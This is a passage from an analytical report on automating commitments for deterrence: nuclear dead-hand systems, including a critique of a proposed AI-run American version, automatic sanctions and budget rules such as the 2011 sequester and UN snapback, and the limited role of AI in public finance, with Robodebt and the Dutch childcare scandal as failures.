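The system's present condition is also uncertain. Korobushin said in 1992 that it was off except in a crisis, but Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept it on combat alert at all times. Both could be right if crews stay on duty while the launch function is switched off. Thompson said in 2009 that it was still in place on lower alert, and Viktor Yesin, a retired commander of Russia's missile forces, has since said that it works and has been improved. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* reports that Russia has been modernising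 its nuclear command and early-warning networks, so it is plausible that Perimeter has received money too. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines. These statements do not show how much the system can now do without people.

The United States dealt with the danger to its leaders mainly by giving authority to more people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions are almost the same. Some early B-52 bombers also had a true dead man's switch, which would detonate their nuclear weapons if the crew were incapacitated and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

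### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, begin by describing how the time available to respond to an attack has shrunk. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles later cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles can also fly low along winding routes, so radar detects them late or not at all.

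Their next premise is that the leadership might survive an attack but be unable to respond. The president needs a working network to learn of the attack, consult advisers and send an order. An enemy could destroy parts of that network with its first missiles, and the survivors might then face confusion and false information. They argue that deterrence weakens once an adversary believes it could prevent American retaliation this way.

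They consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans before it retaliated. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place its own fast missiles near its rivals to give both sides a reason to negotiate, but the plan would fail if a single rival refused.

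The fourth option is automation. The president would decide in advance how to respond to particular attacks, and AI would detect an attack, choose the appropriate approved response and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin say this goes well beyond Perimeter because the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the threat. They also admit that AI has failed in many cases, that it cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play as it learned the board game Go, and that it might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree".

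The argument is weakest where it concludes from short warning times that retaliation must be fast. Retaliating quickly does not stop missiles already in the air, so it would not save the Americans whose deaths count against the first remedy. Speed matters mainly for weapons that the enemy could destroy on the ground. Submarines at sea can wait if an order can still reach them. Better communications and a clear line of succession would help get that order through without giving a machine authority to launch.

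### What Lowther and McGiffin would let the machine decide

The article drew many responses, most of them hostile. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He said that the title was meant to draw readers to a neglected subject and that AI was just one of four alternatives. He argued that people also err under stress, and that the United States had avoided nuclear miscalculations and mistakes by layering its safeguards, not by expecting individuals to be perfect. He added that an AI system would need similar layers and that the country would adopt one only after several technologies had matured.

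Lowther kept the idea of deciding in advance. He predicted that the usual order of "detect, decide, direct" might become "decide, detect, direct", with the president deciding before the attack.

About five years after the original article, he and McGiffin explained how the system would work in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would review a set of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president which of those responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match them to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary about the switch.

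In automatic mode, the AI seems to have decision-making authority, which the article claims to avoid giving it. The president would have decided in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, but the system would still decide whether an attack was happening and which kind it was, and no real attack would match a scenario exactly. If incoming missiles could be heading for either missile silos or a nearby city, the system's classification might determine whether the United States destroyed the enemy's silos or its cities. The article doesn't describe any step where a person would confirm the classification.

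| System | What sets off retaliation | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, as probably deployed | Nuclear explosions on home soil and no link to the leadership | Officers in the bunker launch the command rockets |
| Rejected Soviet designs | Sensor readings, or no order to stop within a set time | The leadership switches the system on |
| American pre-delegation | Signs of nuclear explosions and no contact with national leaders | A military commander orders retaliation |
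| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | Detection of incoming weapons | The president chooses the responses and switches the mode on |

The American system could also act earlier than Perimeter, while the weapons were still in the air, when a false alarm is hardest to rule out. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, so a faulty radar reading alone should not set it off.

Lowther and McGiffin would guard against false alarms mainly by having several algorithms of different design examine the same data and requiring all of them to agree. In an example with invented figures, each of three algorithms wrongly reports an attack in one case out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in one case out of a billion. But if one error in ten comes from a misleading signal that fools all of them, they will be wrong together in about one case out of 10,000, or 100,000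 times as often. Algorithms that use the same satellites and train on the same records are likely to share some errors.

Requiring all three algorithms to agree would also delay the response to some real attacks. If each algorithm recognises 99% of real attacks and their errors are independent, all three will recognise about 97%. The proposal passes the remaining cases to a person, who would then have even less time than the president has now.

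### Weapons that already fire without individual approval

Automatic defence is much more common than automatic retaliation. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without an operator approving the shot. The Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air-defence system also have automatic modes. Israel's Trophy system, which protects tanks, has to intercept rockets faster than a crew could react.

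These weapons need automation for speed, not to make a threat credible. A captain whose ship is seconds from being hit wants to shoot down the missile, so there is no commitment problem to solve. The weapons usually fire at munitions at close range, and the crew can switch them off between attacks. A mistake can still kill people, for instance if the system identifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, but it doesn't commit the state to striking another country.

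Israel's Harpy drone is closer to an offensive use of automation. It circles over an area, searches for emissions from enemy radars and dives into one it finds. A person chooses when and where to send it, but nobody has to approve the particular radar it attacks.

### Retaliation from a distance

Drones and uncrewed vessels could extend the use of automatic fire from self-defence to retaliation. No government is publicly known to have programmed them to retaliate without human approval, so analysts have to predict the consequences from deterrence theory.

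Drones could carry out the limited punishments for which automation looked useful. Suppose a state wants to seize an islet worth 10 to it, and drones would sink ships worth 5 in response. By the earlier threshold, the attacker should hold back only if it puts the chance of punishment above 10/15, or about 0.67. A government expected to hesitate half the time would not deter it, but a system expected to respond nine times in ten would. Drones also put no crew at risk, which makes it easier to believe that humans would choose to retaliate and reduces the need for automation.

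Because drones carry no crew, they are a weaker trip wire than crewed forces. Killing soldiers gives their government a strong reason to fight, whereas sinking an uncrewed boat destroys only equipment. A state might try to compensate with a rule that any attack on its vessels will trigger a strike on the base that launched it.

To follow such a rule, the system would have to identify the attacker. Perimeter's sensors need to recognise nuclear explosions, which few other events resemble. An uncrewed vessel that stops transmitting may have hit a mine, suffered a software fault or sailed into a storm, and if someone did sink it, it may not be clear who. Drones also routinely lose contact because enemies jam their signals. A rule that treated lost contact as evidence of attack would therefore be far more likely to cause a false launch if it were applied to uncrewed vessels than to a nuclear command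 bunker.

Lowther and McGiffin list Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle, among the threats to American command. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so its commanders might struggle to recall it, even if a person had ordered the launch.

### AI in nuclear command and control in late 2026

Nuclear command includes watching for attacks, planning, sending orders and keeping track of forces, as well as deciding whether to launch. Computers have long helped with several of these tasks. In the Soviet system, if there were more than a set number of signs of an attack, the warning might go to the highest levels automatically, without officers confirming it first. The supreme commander still had to decide what to do.

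In the United States, known plans for AI involve such supporting tasks. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The command is replacing old communications and warning systems, and algorithms that read sensor data have an obvious use in checking satellite detections of a launch against radar, as the United States already does. The military used AI to sort targets for conventional weapons in the war against Iran. This shows that American forces will use such tools on a large scale, but not that they have given them any nuclear authority.

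Russia's Perimeter system long predates today's AI models, and no public evidence shows that Russia has added one to it. The Chinese procurement records mentioned earlier show no requests for AI in nuclear decisions. Britain and France disclose little about any use of AI in supporting roles.

North Korea has made the most explicit written commitment to automatic retaliation. A law it adopted in September 2022 orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry out the strike.

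## Could automatic control of public money deter an attack?

A state that would never let a machine control its missiles might still automate part of its budget, because officials can usually correct a mistaken payment. An automatic budget rule could help prevent an attack in three ways. It could spend money before any attack to show that the state is willing to fight. It could pay for mobilisation or impose sanctions after an attack, so that a potential attacker expects to suffer for attacking. It could also stop the state's own leaders from financing a war of aggression, which would give a neighbour that fears attack less reason to strike first.

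No developed proposal for an AI-run budget exists, so the evidence comes from one formal theory of signalling and from automatic rules that officials run without AI.

### Committing to a signal in advance

A government that would give way if attacked still wants to look determined, so it will copy any signal that requires it to give up less than it gains from the deception. Without a binding rule, a government that would resist can therefore signal this credibly only by giving up about as much as a bluffing government would gain.

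Sawada and colleagues avoid this expense with the scheme introduced earlier. A state commits to a signalling rule before it learns its own resolve, but it stays free to fight or give way. The challenger sees both the rule and the signal. Because an irresolute state can no longer choose its signal, the signal only has to be visibly different from the alternative.

An example with invented figures shows how much a binding rule could save a resolved state. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 12.5 to an irresolute state, and looking resolved would deter four in five challengers. Posing as resolved is then worth 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 to the irresolute state, so without the rule a resolved state must spend about 10 to distinguish itself. With the rule, it can take the cheapest action a rival will notice, which might cost 0.1.

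The rule must also specify which kind of state pays. Suppose the state has a 0.8 probability of being resolved.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Cost when paid | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding rule | Resolved state | 10 | 8 |
| Binding rule, usual meaning | Resolved state | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Binding rule, reversed meaning | Irresolute state | 0.1 | 0.02 |

When a state is more likely to be resolute than irresolute, the best rule in Sawada and colleagues' model is to charge it only if it is irresolute. This is the cheapest rule because the state is less likely to have to pay. Doing nothing then signals resolve and spending money signals weakness, which they call the reversal of meaning.

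The reversal would be awkward in practice, because a government would have to hold an exercise whose published meaning was that it did not intend to fight, and a rival that had not studied the rule would conclude the opposite. In the toy case the reversal saves only 0.06, while the binding rule saves 7.92. A real state would probably do better to keep the usual meaning and forgo the small extra saving.

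The theory also implies that if the cheapest visible action is enough, a small state whose ministries and courts reliably follow the law could signal as clearly as a rich state.

### When a penalty for backing down works better

The rule saves money, but war is just as likely under it as under ordinary costly signalling. In both cases, war happens only when a resolved state meets a challenger that nobody can deter, which in the toy case is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16% of disputes.

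The rule does not protect a state that is unwilling to fight, because the challenger sees that it will give way and takes the territory. This is a serious limitation for a government that hopes to deter attacks even over things it would rather not fight for. A large penalty for backing down would serve such a government better.

Suppose the irresolute state has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 8. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 12.5 − 8 = −1.75, so any penalty for backing down above 1.75 will make it fight. It then deters four challengers in five and fights the fifth, which is worth 0.8 × 12.5 − 0.2 × 1.75 = 9.65 on average, compared with roughly nothing under the spending rule. The drawback, which Fearon stressed, is that war now happens in 20% of disputes instead of 16%.

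Sawada and colleagues find that a large enough penalty gives the defender a higher expected payoff than even the cheapest committed spending. When the available penalty is too small to stop bluffing, the spending rule gives the defender the higher expected payoff and also makes war less likely. The scheme therefore suits a state that can commit its treasury in advance but cannot convincingly commit itself to fight.

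Some existing arrangements come close to such a rule. American DEFCON levels match military preparations to degrees of threat, and federal regulations describe graduated mobilisation as part of deterrence. During the Cuban missile crisis, the defence secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Soviet Union would notice any reduction in the American alert. He wanted the bomber force to stand down soon anyway, because the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. Officials were deciding day by day how long to keep sending the signal. Sawada and colleagues propose removing that choice by law or by algorithm.

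### The 2011 sequester

The United States has tested whether a legislature can bind its own future spending. The Budget Control Act of August 2011 directed a joint committee of Congress to find at least $1.5 trillion in deficit reduction over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in reductions by January 2012, automatic cuts known as the sequester would start in 2013. About half of the law's planned savings were to come from defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Budget and the Budget Control Act* (2019).

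Congress used sequesters, which are automatic spending cuts, to threaten itself. Phil Gramm, who co-wrote the 1985 law that introduced them, said the aim had never been to trigger one but "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action" (Congressional Research Service, *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process*, 2025). In 2011 the threat failed. Congress passed no agreement by the deadline, and the cuts began, though later and smaller than planned.

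Congress then spent most of the decade undoing them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) shows how successive laws changed each year's defence spending limit.

| Fiscal year | Limit set in 2011 ($ billion) | Limit after automatic cuts | Limit after later laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 546 | 492 | 518 |
| 2015 | 566 | 511 | 521 |
| 2017 | 590 | 535 | 551 |
| 2019 | 616 | 561 | 647 |
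| 2021 | 644 | 589 | 672 |
| Total, 2013–2021 | 5,328 | 4,834 | 5,273 |

The automatic cuts were supposed to lower the defence limits by $494 billion over the nine years. The limits ended up only $55 billion below the original figures, about a ninth of the threatened reduction. War spending was also outside the limits, because the law exempted money that Congress and the president designated for overseas operations or emergencies. It did not define those terms or cap the amount.

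The rule bound Congress for a while. From 2013 to 2017 the defence limits were a total of $177 billion below the 2011 figures, nearly two-thirds of what the automatic cuts would have taken in those years. Loosening the limits required a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so the cuts lasted as long as the parties could not agree on a replacement. From 2018 the limits were higher than they would have been without any automatic cuts.

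Cuts to benefit programmes such as Medicare lasted much longer. Congress repeatedly extended them, most recently to 2032, and used some of the extensions to offset higher spending limits elsewhere. Legislators found it easier to keep a rule when its cuts were several years away.

A foreign rival studying this record would have reason to doubt an American promise to spend or withhold money automatically for ten years, but less reason to doubt one that had to last only a few months, particularly if Congress was divided.

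### Snapback sanctions on Iran

A rule is harder to repeal when repeal needs the consent of a government that wants to keep it. The United Nations Security Council used this approach in resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal and set out how the UN would lift its sanctions on Iran. Under a procedure known as snapback, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of a significant breach (UN News, 2025). The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned.

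A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback a veto could only stop sanctions relief from continuing. Britain, France or the United States could therefore each bring the sanctions on Iran back, and Russia and China could not prevent this by themselves.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran less than a month before the Security Council voted on 19 September 2025 on whether to continue sanctions relief. The procedure was due to expire at the end of October, according to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025). Four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations record. The Council on Foreign Relations (2025) reports that a week later the Security Council also rejected a Russian and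 Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

Snapback bound the Security Council much more firmly than the sequester bound Congress. It bound individual governments less firmly than the Council, both before and after the vote. The three European governments chose when to trigger it. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that they also offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and addressed its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. After the vote, each country still had to enforce the sanctions within its own borders. According to the United Nations record of the Council's meeting on 26 September, one delegate reminded all member states that they were obliged to comply.

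This threat also failed, over ten years, to produce the behaviour it was meant to secure. The Europeans said Iran had not engaged seriously with their offer, while Iran's foreign minister said his government had made workable proposals. One possible reason is that the extra punishment was too small. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, so Iran was already bearing much of the cost. In the terms used earlier, a high *q* cannot make up for an *L* that is low compared with what the target wants.

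The threat also concerned a nuclear programme, so it is weak evidence of whether sanctions can deter an invasion. But allies could copy the voting rule, for instance by setting up a common mobilisation fund that pays out after an attack unless every contributor agrees to stop it. To block the payout, an attacker would have to win over all the contributors, whereas with an ordinary fund it might need only one to object.

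### Sanctions written before an attack on Taiwan

American legislators have tried to set the punishment for an attack on Taiwan in advance. Senators Dan Sullivan and Roger Marshall first introduced such a bill in 2022 (Taipei Times, 2024), and Sullivan introduced another version with Tammy Duckworth in 2024. The 2024 bill would impose comprehensive sanctions if China's armed forces began military aggression against the island (Office of Senator Dan Sullivan, *Sullivan & Duckworth Introduce Bipartisan S.T.A.N.D with Taiwan Act of 2024*, 2024).

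The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *Sanctions Targeting Aggressors of Neighboring Democracies with Taiwan Act of 2026*, would require the president to decide at least every 30 days whether China had carried out or was about to carry out certain acts, including a blockade, a missile attack and the seizure of an outlying island. If the president decided that China had, sanctions on Chinese leaders would follow within three days and higher tariffs within fifteen.

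The bill's sanctions depend on a political judgement, so they are not automatic despite these deadlines. A president who wanted to avoid sanctions could decide that nothing on the list had happened. Congress could make the decision instead by joint resolution, and the bill speeds this up by giving committees two days and limiting Senate debate to ten hours. The president could still veto the resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

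The president could also soften the punishment afterwards by waiving measures for 90 days at a time, as often as he liked, if he first told Congress that a waiver served American interests and Taiwan's security. The bill calls for tariffs of "up to" 500% on Chinese goods, so a much smaller increase would also comply. The president could not, however, waive the tariffs on certain third countries that supply China, including state sponsors of terrorism.

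Another weakness is that the trigger covers an attack that China is planning and about to launch. Sanctions imposed at that point might serve as a last warning, but China would already be suffering part of the punishment for invading. It would have less to lose by going ahead, unless it believed that calling off the attack would get the sanctions lifted. The bill does let the president end them if China has stopped and has renounced such acts.

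Other senators proposed preparing sanctions without committing to them. The U.S. Senate's *Deter PRC Aggression Against Taiwan Act* (2025) would create a task force to pick targets for sanctions, study the effects on the American economy and coordinate with allies. The version that came out of committee states that none of the sanctions it identifies "are self-executing". The Office of Congresswoman Young Kim (2026) announced a similar bill in the House. A ready list would let a president act faster, which might make the threat a little more believable, but the president would still be free to do nothing.

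Neither approach has bound anyone so far. Supporters of the stricter bill were still introducing it four years after its first version. Both bills are evidence that American legislators see value in announcing economic punishment ahead of time but are reluctant to let it take effect without a new decision.

### Kant's ban on war debt

An automatic rule could also restrain the state that adopts it. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant listed preliminary articles, conditions that states should meet before they could hope for lasting peace. The fourth forbids them to take on national debt for conflicts with other states.

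Kant objected to borrowing for war, but not for roads or for stores against bad harvests. He worried that credit gives a government a war chest larger than the treasure of all other states combined, which it can draw on for a long time before tax revenue runs out. Since rulers are already inclined to make war, he thought such easy funding was a great obstacle to peace. He added that one state's eventual bankruptcy would harm others that had done nothing to cause it.

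In a modern version, a state might program its treasury's payment system to block any borrowing for military operations abroad. This could help prevent an attack by reassuring a neighbour. A state that expects to be invaded next year has a reason to attack now, but less of one if it can see that the other side could not pay for an invasion.

It would be difficult to block aggression without also blocking defence. The same fuel and ammunition serve both, and a state that could not borrow after being invaded would be an easier target. The rule would therefore need an exception for self-defence, but governments routinely claim self-defence when they go to war. Such an exception can matter a great deal. The Budget Control Act limited the regular defence budget but not war funding, which is almost the reverse of what Kant wanted.

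Kant also warned in his essay that other states regard a stored treasure as a threat of war, and would be forced to attack early if they could easily learn its size. A fund for automatic retaliation has to be visible to deter anyone, so it would remove the uncertainty that Kant believed kept other states from attacking. Restricting what the fund can buy might reduce the danger, because money that can pay only for shelters, mines and coastal defences is less alarming than money that could also buy bombers.

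### Where a fiscal commitment could fail

A legislature can repeal a spending rule even if software carries it out, and parliament can order the treasury to switch the software off. By the earlier threshold, an attacker that would gain 10 without sanctions and lose 40 with them holds back if it thinks the sanctions are more than 20% likely to survive repeal and waivers. If it would lose only 15, that likelihood must exceed 40%. A rule that might be repealed or waived could therefore still deter an attack if the sanctions were severe enough. But severe sanctions also do more damage to the economy of the country imposing them, which gives its leaders more reason to waive them.

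A spending signal also requires someone to measure resolve, which is how much a government values the thing in dispute. No sensor can measure that. If the rule relies on the government's own report, an irresolute government will claim to be resolved, because the claim is worth 10 to it in the toy case. Sawada and colleagues suggest that automated systems could evaluate resolve but do not explain how. They also leave for future research the case in which a state can interfere with its own algorithm.

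A rough calculation suggests that such interference would make the signal of resolve least reliable for states that people already suspect of being irresolute. Suppose that one irresolute state in ten manages to send the signal, either because officials alter the data or because the system misjudges the state. If 80% of states are resolved, a challenger that sees the signal can still be about 98% sure of a fight. If only 20% are resolved, it can be about 71% sure. With the earlier figures (an even chance of victory and a war that costs the challenger 8), the prize needed to make an attack worthwhile falls from 16 under a perfect rule to about 15 in the first case and about 9 in the second.

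A state could reduce this problem by tying the rule to things that are hard to fake, such as a recorded parliamentary vote or the number of its own troops stationed in the disputed area. These are imperfect measures of resolve, but the challenger can check them.

Rivals could also manipulate the trigger. If a law requires a state to buy ammunition whenever its neighbour masses troops at the border, the neighbour can drain the state's budget with repeated cheap exercises. Each exercise might cost the neighbour a twentieth of what the state spends in response. The state loses less if it needed the ammunition anyway, which is a reason to buy useful equipment rather than literally burn money. An annual spending limit would also help, though the neighbour could then exhaust the limit before a real attack. As with any published rule, a rival could also stop just short of the trigger, for example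 by harassing ships without declaring a blockade.

Finally, public spending takes time to have an effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is generally a delay between a legislature authorising spending and the government paying it out. Factories then need time to turn the money into weapons. Sanctions can take legal effect in days but may need months to do serious damage, while an invader could seize a small island in a weekend.

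Delay matters less for punishment than for defence. An attacker that expects to lose 40 over the following two years has reason to hold back even if it loses nothing in the first week. Delay also gives officials time to notice a false trigger and cancel a payment, though it lets the attacker lobby for a waiver and present its conquest as settled. Money released after an invasion mostly comes too late to repel it, so an automatic rule for defence would have to pay for forces near the border while the country was still at peace.

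## How much authority over public money do AI systems have now, and how has automation failed there?

No government appears to have let an AI system set its budget or decide alone who wins a major public contract. Finance ministries mostly use AI to make forecasts, sort data and find payments worth checking. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania have announced bolder plans but have so far delivered much less. The best-known failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, came from simpler systems that helped decide who owed money to the state.

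### What finance ministries use AI for

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed these uses in *AI in public financial management*. It found that AI mainly automates small tasks and advises by making predictions. That puts most current uses at the lowest of the four levels of delegation.

The AI tools that Sweden, South Korea and Brazil use in public finance provide information but don't decide how to spend money. Sweden's financial management authority has a model that forecasts GDP and shows how much each variable affects the forecast. South Korea's dBrain+ system combines data from 46 institutions, including the tax service and the central bank, to look for financial risks. Brazil's treasury uses AI to classify local government spending, which cut the work from 1,000 hours to 8 with over 97% accuracy.

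France's tax agency uses AI to warn of municipalities heading for financial trouble. In a 2022 trial, the system flagged about 1,000 of 2,500 municipalities. An older algorithm had missed about 17% of those. Some of the new warnings may have been wrong, but a false alarm does little harm when the agency responds by offering advice.

The French agency also uses AI to choose which payment requests its staff should check. Staff still judge the requests the software selects, but it has more influence here than in forecasting because a bad request it misses may go through unexamined.

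Finance ministries have been slower to adopt AI that recommends what to do. The OECD's *Public financial management* warns that such systems could change who is accountable for decisions. The age of existing software is also a practical obstacle, since most OECD countries with a central financial management system have one that is more than ten years old.

Kosovo has given software more direct control over spending, but the software follows a fixed rule and doesn't use AI. When an agency prepares a tender, the procurement system checks whether the budget has money for it. Once the agency publishes the tender, the system reserves the money until the process ends. Albeu's *Kosovo prepares to modernize public procurement* reports that the head of the procurement regulator credits this link between procurement and the budget with a 30–35% fall in signed contracts in the first nine months of 2026.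 Other causes may have contributed, but a simple budget check can have large effects when it applies to a whole government.

### The UAE's plan for half of government

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) would run half of government sectors, services and operations within two years. The Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, promises "autonomous execution and decision-making". Taken literally, that phrase describes the upper two levels of delegation. But the announcement does not specify which decisions an agent may take alone, who signs for a payment or how an official could reverse one.

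Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, has since said that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that people and AI systems will audit the agents continuously. He said in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* that the government had ruled out about 30% of services because a mistake there would be too risky. The first agents cover areas that include procurement and tax auditing. A procurement agent could do anything from drafting documents to choosing the winner, so its authority is unclear from the label alone. A log would help auditors find a bad payment, but it would not prevent one unless somebody checked it in time.

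The services already running are mostly routine. The state news agency WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) describes an Abu Dhabi platform that automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments. Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days. Both examples come from individual emirates, but the target covers federal operations, which are due to change over within two years, according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026).

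The federal project is still at an early stage. In May 2026 officials were identifying what they needed to reach the target, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. The Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared technical platform, FedAI, only in late November. A new assistant for the public will not be available until March 2027, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026).

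Even if the UAE meets its target, AI may control far less than half of public money. A ministry with ten services could automate the five that handle the smallest sums and still count as half automated.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said that an AI-generated minister called Diella would manage and award all public tenders. He promised that tenders would become "100 per cent free of corruption" (The New Daily, *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption*, 2025).

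Diella had started that January as a chatbot, and it was not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella as a minister and made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. The Albanian Government's cabinet list describes his role the same way. A legal expert told DW that the constitution requires a minister to be a physical person. As prime minister, Rama therefore answers for any mistake Diella makes.

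Rama later dropped the claim that Diella would make decisions. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. He said its job was to process data and give quick answers.

Albania's government still plans a much larger role for AI in procurement. At a press conference transcribed in the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and that the World Bank had cleared them. The system would collect companies' records from more than 40 public registries, help draft technical requirements, calculate the maximum price and evaluate bids. Anyone with a complaint could have the whole process reviewed manually.

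On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new model for centralised purchasing (Koha Jonë, *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026). AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, but work on the system was only beginning (Albeu, *Rama on the new procurement model*). Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). Fourteen months after the original promise, there was no sign that Diella had awarded a tender.

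Prosecutors have been investigating the agency that built Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that they accuse senior officials of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. Prosecutors have brought charges but no indictments, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Whatever the outcome, the case points to a weakness in using software to prevent corruption, because the people who choose its data, write its rules and maintain it can still take bribes.

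| System | What it does | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and monitoring in Sweden, South Korea and Brazil | Gives officials figures and warnings | Advises |
| French payment checks | Chooses which requests staff examine | Advises, but may let errors pass unseen |
| Albania's planned procurement system | Prepares tenders and evaluates bids | Prepares, if an official still has to approve the award |
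| Abu Dhabi's automatic renewals | Renews certain licences and appointments | Probably acts unless someone stops it |
| Kosovo's budget check | Reserves money for a tender | Acts by a fixed rule until the tender ends or officials cancel it |

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, launched in 2016 to recover welfare overpayments, used no AI, but it had more power over people's money than most of the systems in the table. People receiving benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, and the tax office had their annual income. The system spread the annual figure evenly across the year and compared it with what each person had reported. If the numbers did not match, it could treat the difference as a debt.

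Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly reports no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the remaining 13. The system averages her annual income of 26,000 dollars over the whole year, which gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200, the system calculates that she should have received only 200. It bills her 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or 5,200 dollars in total, although she owes nothing.

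According to the OECD, the scheme sent debt notices without a person checking them first. Recipients who disagreed had to produce old pay records, sometimes from employers they had left years before. At its busiest, the scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as officials had started in a year under the earlier manual process.

The OECD puts the total at 470,000 incorrect notices worth €775 million. The Australian judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 used a higher figure for the unlawful debts, about A$1.76 billion.

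A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet still did not make clear that the law would have to change. When an independent tribunal later ruled against individual debts, those debts were cancelled, but the department neither appealed nor applied the reasoning to other cases, and the rule stayed in place.

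The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in May 2020 it promised refunds. The commission found that a scheme meant to save billions had cost more than it saved. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme. The government accepted, at least in principle, 56 of the commission's 57 recommendations, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

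### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch software had less formal authority, but many families suffered even greater harm. The Netherlands pays working parents an allowance that covers part of their childcare costs. After a fraud scandal in 2013 caused political outrage, the tax administration pursued suspected cheats aggressively. It often reclaimed a whole year's allowance over missing paperwork or a small unpaid contribution.

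For example, a family with childcare costs of €10,000 might receive an allowance of €8,000 and have to pay the other €2,000 itself. If the parents could prove payment of only €1,800 of their share, they might have to repay all €8,000, which is 40 times the missing €200.

A learned model helped choose which families the administration would investigate. It gave applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory. The officials were not told why the model had scored a family as risky, so they had little basis for questioning the score.

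Officials, not the model, set the repayment under a strict reading of the law. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019, so parents could appeal to a judge and still lose. The administration also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. Some families lost their homes or went deeply into debt.

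In 2017 a legal adviser at the tax administration wrote that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not act on her memo. The national ombudsman also called for compensation that year. Opposition members of parliament and journalists kept asking questions, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticized parliament and the courts as well as the government.

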